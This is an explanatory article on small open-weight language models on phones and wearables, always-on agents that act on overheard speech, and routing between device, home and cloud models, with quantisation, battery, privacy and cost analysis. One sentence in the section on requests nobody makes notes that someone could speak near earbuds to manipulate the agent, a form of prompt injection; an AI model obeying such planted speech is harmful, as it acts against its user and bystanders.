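# Safety of small open-weight models in always-on personal agents and tiered device-to-cloud systems

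## Small open-weight models and the devices that can run them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces new text one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. The model's output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that its developer sets through training. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence restricts how they are used.

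Most people use hosted language models, through a website or an app that sends their words to a provider's servers. A local model runs on hardware that the user holds, such as a phone, a laptop or a desktop computer. Here, a small model is one that fits on a phone, a wearable or one consumer graphics card. In 2026, such models range from under 1 billion to about 30 billion parameters. Alibaba's MNN-Pocket-0.3B is near the bottom of that range, with about 300 million parameters in a 173 MB file, according to kv.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B*. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is near the top, with 29.6 billion parameters, according to *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, Meta's model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

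A model on its own only produces text. To do anything else it needs an agent runtime, the program around the model that feeds it data, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a structured instruction, such as `create_event("dentist", "Friday 15:00")`, which the model outputs and the runtime recognises and carries out, in this case by adding the entry to the calendar. Google's FunctionGemma, a model with 270 million parameters, does little besides produce tool calls. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*, it turns ordinary requests into calls that switch on the flashlight, create a contact, send an email or open the Wi-Fi settings. Larger models chain their calls. The runtime returns the result of each call to the model as new text, and the model produces the next call, until the task ends. An always-on agent is software that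 uses a model in this way continuously, watching for events and acting on them without a new request each time.

When the weights, memory and runtime are all on the user's own device, an agent can act on a request without going through a company's server. The user pays no per-token fee, and private data can stay on the device. But there is also no provider to refuse a request, keep a log or close an account, as there is with a hosted model, and most of the safety questions about these systems arise from this. Many systems combine a small model on the device with a larger one in the cloud for harder work.

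### What fits in memory

To run at a usable speed, a model needs its weights in the device's working memory. The number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight, gives the size in bytes. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so for a model with 27 billion parameters:

27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes = 54 GB

No phone has that much memory, and few laptops do. At 1.125 bits per weight the same model shrinks to a fourteenth of the size:

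27 billion × 1.125 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.8 billion bytes = 3.8 GB

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so each weight loses precision. To limit this loss, the usual method divides the weights into small groups and stores a number called a scale, at higher precision, for each group. The computer approximates each original weight by multiplying its short code by its group's scale.

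PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, has pushed weight compression close to its limit. Its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes two compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the 1-bit version, each weight is either −1 or +1, multiplied by a scale shared across its group. PrismML counts 1.125 bits per weight, and the extra 0.125 is what a 16-bit scale adds if 128 weights share it (16 ÷ 128). In the ternary version, each weight is −1, 0 or +1. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and adding the same 0.125 gives the company's figure of 1.71.

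The published sizes are 3.9 GB for the 1-bit version and 5.9 GB for the ternary one. Both are slightly above what the formula gives, probably because 27 billion is a rounded count. Actual files can be larger. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports a ternary file of about 7.2 GB in the format for llama.cpp, a free program that runs quantised models. That is roughly the size expected from two whole bits per weight plus the scales. The bit counts in labels are also approximate. A "2-bit" build of the same Qwen model averages 2.8 bits per weight, and PrismML lists a good 4-bit build at 18 GB, though exactly four bits per weight would take 13.5 GB.

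A phone also gives an app much less memory than its advertised total. PrismML says a model on a 12 GB iPhone gets about 6 GB, which must also hold a cache of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text being processed. The 1-bit version leaves about 2 GB for the cache, while the ternary version leaves almost nothing, and PrismML intends it for laptops.

Most of the evidence on how much quality is lost to compression comes from PrismML's own tests. Across 15 benchmarks, the company reports an average of 85.0 for the original model, 80.5 for the ternary version and 76.1 for the 1-bit version, which it summarises as retaining 95% and 90%. In the 1-bit version, the mathematics score falls only from 95.3 to 91.7, but instruction following falls from 78.4 to 65.8 and tool calls and agent tasks from 80.0 to 66.0. PrismML nevertheless says in its announcement that tool calling stays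 "within a few points of full precision". That is generous for the ternary version, which loses 6 points, and wrong for the 1-bit version, which fits on a phone but loses 14. An agent feeds the result of each call into the next, so this weakness affects it repeatedly during a task.

Milder compression seems to reduce performance only slightly. Meta reports an average loss of 0.2% for the larger of its two roughly 4-bit builds of Muse Glimmer and 1.0% for the smaller, again on its own measurements. Some outside evidence is consistent with this. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) describes a hobbyist who compared several quantised versions of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter models at home and got "mixed results" from a 1-bit build that runs on a machine with 16 GB. None of these figures measures how quantisation affects safety training, which needs separate tests.

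A model that fits in a phone's memory can still use too much battery to run all day. According to The Decoder's summary of PrismML's white paper, the 1-bit Bonsai generates about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and roughly 672 tokens for each percentage point of battery. At that rate, a full charge would last for about 67,000 tokens, or about an hour and forty minutes of continuous generation. PrismML expects an agent to make hundreds of model calls, and 300 calls of 200 tokens each would use most of a charge.

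The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Новый чип A20 Pro — это просто зверь* (2026) that a user named Adrien Grondin ran Bonsai 27B on an iPhone 18 Pro at about twice the speed of the 17 Pro. The 18 Pro's memory can deliver 115.2 GB per second. Producing each token requires reading nearly all of the model's 3.9 GB of weights, so ordinary one-at-a-time generation can't exceed about 30 tokens per second, however fast the processor is. A much smaller model is the likelier choice for continuous work on a battery.

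### Models by device class

Liquid AI, a company that grew out of MIT, built the small open-weight model LFM2.5-2.6B for phones and laptops. In *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (Hugging Face, 2026), the company says it trained the model inside working agent runtimes to teach it to handle their tools and prompts. The table compares LFM2.5-2.6B with other 2026 releases. The figures for Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family, come from The Decoder, and the rest come from the models' developers.

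| Model | Memory | Hardware | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | about 1.3 GB | phone with 6 GB of memory | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 2.5 GB | phone with 8 GB of memory | Apache 2.0 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | under 2.5 GB | phone or laptop | Liquid AI's announcement names none |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | 3.9 GB | iPhone with 12 GB of memory | Apache 2.0 |
| Bonsai 27B, ternary | 5.9 GB | laptop | Apache 2.0 |
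| Muse Glimmer 30B | 16.8 or 19.7 GB | computer with a 24 or 32 GB graphics card | Apache 2.0 |

Muse Glimmer is too large for a phone, although Meta describes it as a model for consumer hardware. Its smaller build would take up more than all the memory in a 12 GB iPhone, and image input adds about 2 GB. At full precision, it needs 64 GB of graphics memory. It can realistically run on a gaming computer or an Apple machine whose processor and graphics share a large pool of memory. Meta measured about 27 tokens per second on an M5 Max before adding a small helper model that drafts text ahead.

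The "E" in Google's model names E2B and E4B stands for effective parameters, the number active while the model runs. Liquid AI lists the full counts as 5.1 billion for E2B and 8 billion for E4B. At four bits each, 5.1 billion weights would take about 2.6 GB, so the 1.3 GB figure presumably covers only the part that has to stay in fast memory.

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the weights, including commercially. Companies have used this freedom to build on each other's models. Bonsai began as an Alibaba model, and Nvidia retrained Gemma 4 E4B into its own assistant model for phones, home systems and robots, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia’dan sadece 4 GB’lık yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Some other licences are more restrictive. The licence for Liquid AI's successor series, LFM3, excludes commercial use by companies with yearly revenue of $10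 million or more, according to ASCII's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*. Because the weights are public, this restriction works only on people who respect it or whom Liquid AI can sue.

The phone rows of the table are already going out of date. LFM3 appeared in late October 2026, and its 1.7-billion-parameter text model takes about 1 GB at four-bit precision. Two weeks earlier, PrismML released ternary models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters that take 0.43, 0.95 and 2 GB. According to company figures reported in IT之家's *Ternary Bonsai 2 系列 AI 模型登场*, the smallest runs at up to 120 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max and the largest at up to 34.

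### The lag behind the frontier

The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given moment, consisted of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to the index that the research institute Epoch AI keeps and mentions in *Our latest work*. Both models are hosted. Epoch AI's newest estimate for consumer hardware dates from August 2025. It compared models small enough to run on a single top gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090 at under $2,500, with the best models of any kind, and found that the small models could match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

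A shorter, widely cited estimate from Epoch AI in May 2026 put open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones. It covers open-weight models of any size, and the best of them are too large to run on home hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 TB, some 90 times as much as the smaller build of Muse Glimmer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports how much the size limit matters, using a September 2026 study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate for open models. On a composite index of capability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top score. The best that fits on one graphics processor scored 40, which is 23 points below the top score. Tom's Hardware does not say whether that processor is a gaming card or a data-centre part, so the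 gap for home users could be wider.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, allow a rough update of the consumer estimate. Meta's model card gives 85.7 for Gemma 4 31B, an April 2026 model that fits on a large gaming card at four bits. In Epoch AI's table, hosted models had reached 85 by June to August 2025, eight to ten months earlier, so the 2025 estimate still held on this test. The lag for phone models is longer, at about two years. ASCII gives 63.4 for the October 2026 phone model LFM3, close to the 62 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024. Different organisations ran these tests, and a single benchmark is weak evidence, particularly when scores are near its maximum. The lag also depends on the skill being tested. LFM3 scores 71.4 on a test of tool calls, by Liquid AI's own figures, ahead of an Alibaba model more than five times its size that easily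 beats it on the science questions.

The gap may be growing. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to its list of work on *Open-weight models*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall up to nine months behind, because export controls limit their developers' access to chips and American companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. If models that fit on a gaming card stay about a year behind, home computers will be able to do in 2027 or 2028 what only hosted models can do today, without going through a provider.

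### Public weights, local running and control of the runtime

A system can be open, local or under the user's control without being the other two, though people often use these terms interchangeably. Each property affects safety differently. When a model's weights are public, strangers can alter it and nobody can recall it. Where the model runs determines whether a provider sees the requests. Whoever controls the agent runtime decides which tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what gets logged.

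Apple's own iPhone model runs locally, but Apple does not publish its weights. Apple also controls the software around the model and decides what to send elsewhere. The Decoder reports that complex Siri queries run on Nvidia processors in Apple's cloud. The phone's owner cannot replace the model or change these rules. Google has the same control over Gemini Nano, which runs on over 140 million Android devices. The next version of Gemini Nano builds on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, according to The Decoder. A close relative of a model that Google supervises on one phone can therefore run unsupervised on another.

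When an open-weight model runs in a data centre, the hosting company receives the requests and can refuse them, even if it has never trained a model itself. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 don't own the hardware to run it, so they send their requests to a company that does. Using open-weight models this way is common. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, had open weights. Small models are hosted too. Liquid AI advertises that one data-centre chip can produce about 1.3 billion tokens a day with LFM2.5-2.6B. The customer may still control the agent runtime, which can run on a laptop and call the hosted model over the network.

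Running a model locally does not guarantee that everything stays on the device. Google's AI Edge Gallery app runs Gemma 4 on the phone, but its built-in tools, such as Wikipedia search and maps, need an internet connection. Google supplies the initial tools, and developers can write and share others.

Users who run a model at home can control the whole system. Someone with a suitable graphics card can download Muse Glimmer, run it with llama.cpp as a server that only their own computer can reach, and connect it to an agent runtime such as OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. The user then chooses which files, accounts and tools the agent can access. The OpenClaw setup command on Meta's Hugging Face page includes an option named "accept-risk". Meta recommends additional guardrails, including human confirmation before irreversible actions, but it cannot add them to a runtime on someone else's computer.

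## How an always-on agent turns sensor data into actions

An always-on agent has to detect when something worth acting on has happened. Suppose Ruth is at work, wearing earbuds connected to the phone in her pocket, and her colleague Daniel tells her, "Let's push Thursday's budget review to Friday at three." A few seconds later, the agent moves the review in Ruth's calendar, although neither of them has spoken to it.

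The example is hypothetical, but companies have announced or demonstrated the parts it needs. In September 2026, Qualcomm presented the Snapdragon Sound Elite Gen 2, a chip for earbuds, smart glasses and similar devices. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI audio chip transforms earbuds into always-on 'intelligent' devices*, devices with the chip will run apps in their own memory, gather sound and even video from their surroundings, and take spoken requests that an AI model turns into actions. At the launch, Qualcomm gave no date for the first products, according to Digital Trends' *Snapdragon Sound Elite Gen 2 is built for smarter earbuds with AI*.

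### From a remark to a calendar entry

The process begins with a detector, a tiny program or neural network that runs all the time. It checks for a pattern in a buffer that holds the last few seconds of sound from the microphone, with new sound overwriting the old. In most voice assistants, the pattern is a wake word, which the user says to start a request. A wake-word detector would ignore Daniel's remark, so an agent that acts on overheard conversation needs a detector that responds to ordinary speech. Such an agent therefore processes much more of what people nearby say.

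When the detector finds speech, it starts a larger speech model, which turns the sound into text. Diarisation software, which tells speakers apart, labels the sentence as Daniel's and not Ruth's. This work may take place on the phone. *Privacy-first AI smart glasses run models on-device* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a paired phone does much of the computing for Halo, a $349 pair of smart glasses from Brilliant Labs. One of the company's partners is adapting the models for transcription, wake-word detection and diarisation to run within the phone's limits.

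A language model then shortens the transcript to a note, such as "Budget review moved from Thursday to Friday 15:00, proposed by Daniel". The agent runtime saves the note in persistent memory, which outlasts the conversation and which the agent can search later. Halo's planned memory indexes what the wearer sees and hears. Qualcomm has demonstrated a system for phones called Personal Scribe. According to Digital Trends, it learns from messages, emails and conversations to build a private knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about the user. In Ruth's graph, the note would link Daniel, the review and its new time.

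Next, the runtime gives the agent's model the note, Ruth's calendar and any standing instructions. The model can act, ask Ruth or do nothing. Acting without a request is called proactive action. ABI Research, a technology consultancy, described a similar use for the phone chips that Qualcomm presented in 2025: small always-on processors supply a personal knowledge graph that an agent uses to act before a calendar clash.

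If the model decides to act, it outputs a tool call such as `move_event("budget review", "Friday 15:00")`, and the runtime changes the calendar. Phones can already do this step offline. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Google's FunctionGemma turns a command to create an event for a cooking class into the right call. On a Pixel 7 Pro, a phone from 2022, the model processes 1,916 prompt tokens per second and generates 142. At those speeds, a 500-token prompt and a 30-token call would take about half a second. But the user in the demonstration gives an explicit command, so it doesn't test the harder task Ruth's agent faces, which is inferring a command from a remark between two people.

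The table shows what each stage would usually hold. The storage times are typical of such designs and not taken from a particular product. Makers can choose different times, and Tarre's account of Halo gives no storage period for its memory.

| Stage | What it holds | For how long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | the last few seconds of sound | seconds | software on the earbuds |
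| Speech model | a sound clip and its transcript | minutes, or indefinitely if the runtime keeps recordings | the runtime |
| Memory | a note with names, times and topics | until the user or a deletion rule removes it | the runtime, anyone using the unlocked phone, and any app with access |
| Decision | the note, calendar entries and instructions | seconds, or longer if the runtime keeps a log | the runtime, and anyone who can open the log |
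| Tool call | the changed calendar entry | until someone deletes it | Ruth, the other invitees, the calendar provider if the calendar syncs, and apps with calendar permission |

Even if every model runs locally, the result may leave the phone. If the agent reschedules an event in a shared calendar, the new time is sent to the calendar provider and the other invitees.

Storage limits how much sound a device can keep, but hardly limits text. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample takes up 32 kB per second, or about 1 GB over nine hours. Ziad Asghar, who runs Qualcomm's wearables business, writes in *个人AI在智能可穿戴设备中的兴起* (2026), an article on a consumer survey, that people wear smartwatches for nine hours a day on average. If people near the device talked for all nine hours at 150 words per minute, the transcript would have 81,000 words and take up about half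 a megabyte. A year of such transcripts would take up less than 200 MB, so a phone could keep every transcript for years unless someone sets it to delete them. Some products will keep recordings as well, since Qualcomm advertises "memory retrieval from audio and video recordings" as a use for its Snapdragon Wear Elite, a chip for watches, pins and pendants.

### Why the work happens in stages

A single capable model that listened all day would drain the battery, though it would be a simpler design. The 1-bit version of Bonsai 27B would drain an iPhone 17 Pro Max's battery in about an hour and forty minutes of continuous generation. An earbud's battery holds roughly a hundredth as much energy, so it would last about a minute at the same power.

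Staging reduces the average power by running the expensive models only rarely:

average power = P₁ + f₂P₂ + f₃P₃

Here P₁ is the detector's power draw, P₂ and P₃ are the power draws of the speech and language models while running, and f₂ and f₃ are the fractions of time they run. In an illustrative system, the detector draws 1 milliwatt, the speech model 200 and the language model 3,000. If the speech model runs 3% of the time and the language model 0.1%, the average power is 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 milliwatts. Running all three continuously would take 3,201 milliwatts.

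The detector's accuracy affects both privacy and power use. If it starts the speech model twice as often, average power use rises by 6 milliwatts and the device transcribes twice as much sound. A stricter detector saves power and captures less sound, but it misses more remarks like Daniel's.

Qualcomm builds this division into its hardware. The Wear Elite has a low-power section for always-on tasks and a larger neural processor for models of up to 2 billion parameters, according to Android Central's *Qualcomm's new Snapdragon Wear Elite wants to make AI wearables actually smart*. The Sound Elite Gen 2 has several audio processors, a small neural processor and a general-purpose processor for apps. Qualcomm says it draws up to 40% less power than its predecessor and is up to 30% smaller (Lilly, 2026, *Qualcomm Snapdragon Sound Elite Gen 2 Brings AI Agents To Your Earbuds*). A device maker can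 use the savings for longer battery life or more listening.

Heat is another limit. A chip turns nearly all the power it draws into heat. An earbud has little surface to release that heat and sits against the skin, so it can't tolerate a few watts even briefly, as a phone can.

Memory is even tighter. The predecessor chip, the S7 Gen 1, has 10 MB of working memory and 16 or 32 MB of storage, according to Qualcomm's *S7 Sound Platform Product Brief*. FunctionGemma's 270 million weights would take about 34 MB even at one bit each, more than three times the working memory. The chip can hold a detector but not a language model that understands Daniel's remark. Smart glasses have far more memory. Asghar told Business Today that new glasses use about 2 GB, down from 4 GB in many earlier ones.

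Asghar expects 1-bit models to let wearables run more of the later stages. He said PrismML's method loses very little accuracy when going from four bits to one, but in PrismML's own results, the 1-bit Bonsai scored 14 points below the original model on tool calls and agent tasks. For now, a wearable that needs a stronger model has to use one running on another device or in the cloud. The Sound Elite Gen 2 includes low-power Wi-Fi so that earbuds can contact cloud services without a phone.

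Running the models in stages saves power but makes the system less reliable, because each model depends on the previous model's output. If Daniel said "Friday at three, if the room's free" and the speech model missed the last few words, the language model would receive "Friday at three" as a confirmed time. It could detect the mistake only by checking the audio, which the runtime may already have deleted.

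### What changes when no one makes a request

Sarah McMurray, a product marketing manager at Qualcomm, said the aim of the new chip is to create devices that understand what is happening around the wearer. It "isn't about putting a chatbot in your ear", she said, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘This isn’t about putting a chatbot in your ear’*. The shift from chatbots to such devices matters more for safety than it may seem.

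A chatbot responds when the user asks for something, and the user can compare the answer with the request. Ruth asked for nothing, so her agent has to guess whether there is a task and, if so, what it is. Daniel may have made a suggestion that Ruth was about to refuse. He may have meant a different review, or the voice may have come from a video on someone's laptop. Someone could also say something near the earbuds to manipulate the agent, which is a form of prompt injection.

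Mistakes also last longer than in a chatbot without memory, where a misunderstanding usually ends with the conversation. Ruth's agent saves its misunderstanding as a note, which it then uses as evidence for later decisions. If it wrongly records that budget reviews now take place on Fridays, it may decline other Friday meetings for weeks. If an agent saves 200 notes a day and gets 1% of them wrong (an assumed rate, not a measured one), it adds two false notes a day, or about 730 a year.

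Keeping the original recording beside each note would help Ruth find and correct errors, but it would also preserve Daniel's voice and everything else he said in the clip. One compromise is to store only the speaker, the time and the model's confidence with each note, and to delete notes that nothing later confirms. This makes errors easier to trace but doesn't let anyone check what Daniel said.

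The agent also differs from a chatbot in that it acts while its user is doing something else. Someone who types a request to a chatbot is usually looking at the screen when the answer arrives. Ruth is talking to someone, with her phone in her pocket, and may not see the changed entry until Thursday. Restoring the original entry won't restore her colleagues' plans if the calendar has already sent six of them the new time.

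Asking before each action would prevent many such errors but remove much of the convenience. *Qualcomm survey unsurprisingly finds people want AI agents on their wearables* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse assistant asks before it sends messages or spends money, although users can turn this off. It also points out that an agent is less proactive the more often it has to ask. Frequent requests can also reduce safety, because a person who gets dozens a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

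### Bystanders and wearers

The earbuds process the speech of Daniel, a bystander who didn't buy them or agree to any terms. Whether Ruth needs his consent depends on local recording law. He may not know that the earbuds are processing his speech. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *The winners of the smartphone boom think they know what the next* that new devices may look like jewellery or ordinary glasses, and that people may not realise the devices are recording them. She cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that global shipments of smart glasses were 139% higher in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier.

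Cameras extend this exposure. Qualcomm and the audio company Cleer have shown a concept audio wearable with miniature cameras. Asghar told Business Today that such cameras are meant to give the agent context, for example that a room is full of people and looks like an office. This doesn't require sharp pictures. A low-resolution camera reveals less about each person, but it still records that they were there. Asghar also told Eadicicco that retailers are interested in camera devices that track where shoppers look.

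The main recent evidence on what people want comes from Qualcomm's own survey of more than 12,000 people in six markets. Gangwar reports that around 70% wanted a personal agent they could speak to that would manage their devices, apps and everyday tasks. Nearly half were interested in an AI that learns their routines and acts proactively. About 60% of wearable owners wanted their data kept private or shared only with their approval.

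Qualcomm sells the chips for these products, and Asghar uses the results to argue that Qualcomm's processors meet the demand. All the respondents already owned a wearable or were considering one, so they were probably more favourable than the general public. Even so, they were much less interested in an agent that acts proactively than in one that responds to speech. The survey also can't show how bystanders feel, because it asked people about devices they would wear themselves. Someone who wants control over their own data may not want a colleague's earbuds to keep a record of what they say.

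### The privacy case for local processing

If the models and the memory are on Ruth's phone, the agent can move the meeting without sending Daniel's words to any company. No company then has a central store of conversations that an employee could read, a hacker could steal in bulk, or the company could use for advertising or training. Qualcomm's *Personal AI, now on your wrist* (2026) lists better privacy and faster responses among the benefits of processing on the wearable. Brilliant Labs and its partners say that Halo turns video, images and audio into encrypted embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content, and that the raw versions never leave the phone or glasses.

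This protects bystanders as well as wearers. Daniel has no account with the maker of Ruth's earbuds and no control over its settings, so he benefits if the company never receives his voice.

The protection depends on whether the manufacturer uses local processing in this way, because it can still upload the transcript of speech processed on the device. Qualcomm is helping customers design up to 40 kinds of devices that send consumer data back to the companies selling them, according to Semafor's *Wearable-makers vie to control data*. Asghar told Semafor that the data can also stay on local hardware. But the analyst Carolina Milanesi told Semafor that companies have a commercial reason to collect it, since controlling the data helps them keep users away from competitors.

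Even if nothing leaves the device, people can misuse what is on it. Ruth could search months of notes for everything Daniel said about their manager. A controlling partner could set up an agent on a shared home computer and read summaries of every conversation in the house. People could always record others secretly, but they had to listen to hours of audio to find anything, whereas with a searchable memory they only have to ask one question. Local processing doesn't prevent this, because the person misusing the data controls the device. It may even leave Daniel with fewer options, since there is no company he can ask to delete the data.

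Other apps may also be able to read the agent's data. Phones generally keep each app's files separate, but an app with calendar permission can read the entry that Ruth's agent wrote, including any details copied from the conversation. The separation is often weaker on a home computer. If the runtime stores its memory as ordinary files, any program running under Ruth's account may be able to read them, including malware she installed by accident.

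A thief with the unlocked phone can read the agent's memory just as Ruth can. Encryption protects a locked phone better, but an always-on agent can't use all of it. A phone can make files unreadable whenever the screen is locked. An agent that consults its memory while the phone is in a pocket can't use that setting for the files it needs, because their decryption keys must stay available. A thief would still have to break the phone's other defences to read those files, but would then have short notes on who said what and when, which are easier to use than raw recordings.

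Early deletion helps against all three, because nobody can search, copy or steal a note that no longer exists. If Ruth's agent deleted Daniel's sentence and its own note once she confirmed the new time, the calendar entry would be the only record left. But long-term recall is one of the main features Qualcomm and Brilliant Labs advertise, and an agent that deletes its record of each conversation within a day can't offer it.

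## How tiered systems decide which model does the work

Suppose Ruth also has a subscription to a hosted model and a home computer with a large graphics card. Her agent can now use three models: a small one on her phone, one of about 30 billion parameters at home, and a much larger one in the cloud. Each of these places is a tier. A component called the router decides which tier handles a request, and escalation means passing a request from a smaller model to a larger one.

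A tiered system can use a router to choose a model before any model answers, let the small model try first and pass the request to a larger one if its answer seems uncertain, or split the task between models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey dozens of such systems in *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs*. They describe choosing one model for the whole request as simple and fast, but warn that it can send uncertain requests to the wrong model. Splitting a task gives finer control but requires more coordination.

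Many papers on these systems refer to "the edge". Some mean the user's own device and others mean a server near it, so their results are not always comparable.

### Choosing before any model answers

In the simplest design, the router predicts from the request how well the small model would do, compares that prediction with a threshold, and runs only the model it selects. RouteLLM, an influential early router from 2024, was trained to make this prediction using people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Another 2024 system, Hybrid LLM, sent up to 40% fewer requests to the large model with no measurable drop in quality, according to AI World's *The handoff is the hard part* (2026).

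In *ConsRoute*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a newer, three-tier router to predict whether the small model's answer would mean the same as a larger model's. They gave the same requests to all three models, used a separate model to score how closely the answers matched, and adjusted the scores with checks for correctness. They then trained a small network of 5 million parameters to predict the score from the small model's internal state just after it has read the request.

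This adds little work because the small model has to read a request before answering it anyway. The router takes about 21 milliseconds. Qiao and colleagues also tried asking the small model which tier should answer. On school mathematics problems, this was 85.8% accurate, compared with 87.9% for the trained network. Letting the model reason about the choice first raised accuracy to 86.4% but took almost two seconds.

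The predicted score then meets two thresholds. If they were 0.8 and 0.5, a request scoring 0.9 would stay on the device, one scoring 0.6 would go to the middle tier, and one scoring 0.3 would go to the cloud. ConsRoute sets different thresholds for different groups of similar requests, because a loose answer to an open-ended question does less damage than a loose answer to a calculation. For each group, it searches for the thresholds that give the highest value of:

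utility = λ₁ × accuracy − λ₂ × delay − λ₃ × computing cost

The λs are weights that the system's operator chooses. A high λ₁ sends more requests to the cloud, and high values of the other two keep more of them on the device.

In tests on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation, ConsRoute reached at least 95% of the cloud model's quality with 60–65% of its delay and about 70% of its cost. These percentages may instead be shares of the gap between device and cloud, because the paper plots its results on a scale from 0 for the device alone to 100 for the cloud alone. That gap was also narrower than it would be for Ruth. The "device" was a computer with an RTX 3050 graphics card running a model of 1.7 billion parameters, and the "cloud" model had 32 billion, about as many as the one on Ruth's home computer.

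Connectivity affects routing through the delay term. When Qiao and colleagues simulated a poor connection, with a tenth of the normal download speed from the cloud and 3% of data packets lost, the router gradually kept more requests on the device. Delay fell and accuracy dropped modestly. Ruth could therefore ask the same question in the office and on a train, and get the cloud model's answer first and the phone model's answer second, without knowing that a different model had responded.

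A phone often has to make this choice with little information. In *CR^2* (2026), a design for phones linked to a nearby server, the phone first decides whether to handle a request locally, using only the request and a preset balance between accuracy and cost. It would have to contact the server to find out how well the models there would do. The local model also isn't always faster. AI World cites a 2025 study by Yan and Ding in which a phone took over 30 seconds to produce output that the cloud returned in under 10.

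### Letting the small model try first

A cascade tries models in order of size, starting with the smallest. The system scores the small model's answer and returns it to the user if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it discards the answer and sends the request to a larger model. FrugalGPT, from 2023, made this design well known. Qiao and colleagues describe it as arranging models by price and using a small classifier to predict whether each answer was correct. AutoMix, another early system, had the small model judge its own answers.

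Every request in a cascade pays for the small model, and only the escalated ones also pay for the large model:

expected cost = small-model cost + share escalated × large-model cost

If the small model costs 1 unit per request, the large model costs 20, and the system escalates 25% of requests, the expected cost is:

1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6

Always using the large model would cost 20, so the cascade saves 70%. It remains cheaper as long as it escalates fewer than 95% of requests.

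A router that chose in advance and sent the same 25% to the large model would cost 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.75, plus the cost of the router. Excluding the router, the cascade costs 0.25 more because it also runs the small model on that 25% and discards the answers. This is little money, but on a phone the discarded answers may use a lot of battery. At the 1-bit Bonsai's rate of battery use, an agent that makes 300 attempts of 200 tokens a day and escalates a quarter of them would use 22% of an iPhone's full charge on the 75 discarded attempts. Escalated requests also take longer, because the user waits for both models.

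A stricter threshold sends more requests to the large model, which can reduce errors but raises the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small model answers 80 of every 100 requests correctly and the large model would answer all 100 correctly. A threshold that escalates 25 requests might catch 18 of the 20 wrong answers, leaving two errors at a cost of 6 per request. A threshold that escalates 50 might also catch the last two, at a cost of 11 per request.

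This works only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the 25 escalated requests would include about five of the 20 wrong answers, and the other 15 would reach the user. If the small model were most confident where it was wrong, all 20 could reach the user. The cost would be 6 in every case, so an operator who watched only the bill and the escalation rate would see nothing unusual. A stricter threshold would not fix this well, because the errors with the highest scores are the last to be escalated. Catching them all could mean escalating every request, at a cost of 21, which is more than it would cost to use the large model from the start.

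Small models can easily be confident and wrong. A common way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. But a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time. Qiao and colleagues make this criticism of Mixture of Thought, a cascade that relies on such agreement. A separate classifier like FrugalGPT's doesn't rely on the small model's own confidence, but the classifier can also be wrong, especially on requests unlike those it was trained on.

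### Splitting a task between models

Some tasks suit neither model alone. Ruth might ask what she and Daniel have agreed about the budget this year. The answer is spread over months of notes on her phone, too many for the small model to reason about reliably. Sending them all to the cloud would be expensive and would expose everything else in them.

In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) tested a way to divide such work. The cloud model receives the question but not the documents. It writes a short program that cuts the documents into pieces and attaches a simple instruction to each, such as to find a company's 2015 revenue or reply that it isn't there. The program runs on the user's device, where the small model may carry out hundreds of these jobs in parallel. The device drops the empty replies and sends the rest to the cloud model, which either writes the final answer or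 orders another round of jobs.

The cloud model GPT-4o scored 72.4% on questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers when it had full access to the documents, at an average cost of $0.233 per question. A local model with 8 billion parameters scored 44.4% alone. Using the Minions method, the two models together scored 70.9% at $0.042 per question. Narayan and colleagues summarise this as 97.9% of the cloud model's performance at 5.7 times lower cost. A local model with 3 billion parameters improved more, from 21.3% alone to 66.2% with GPT-4o.

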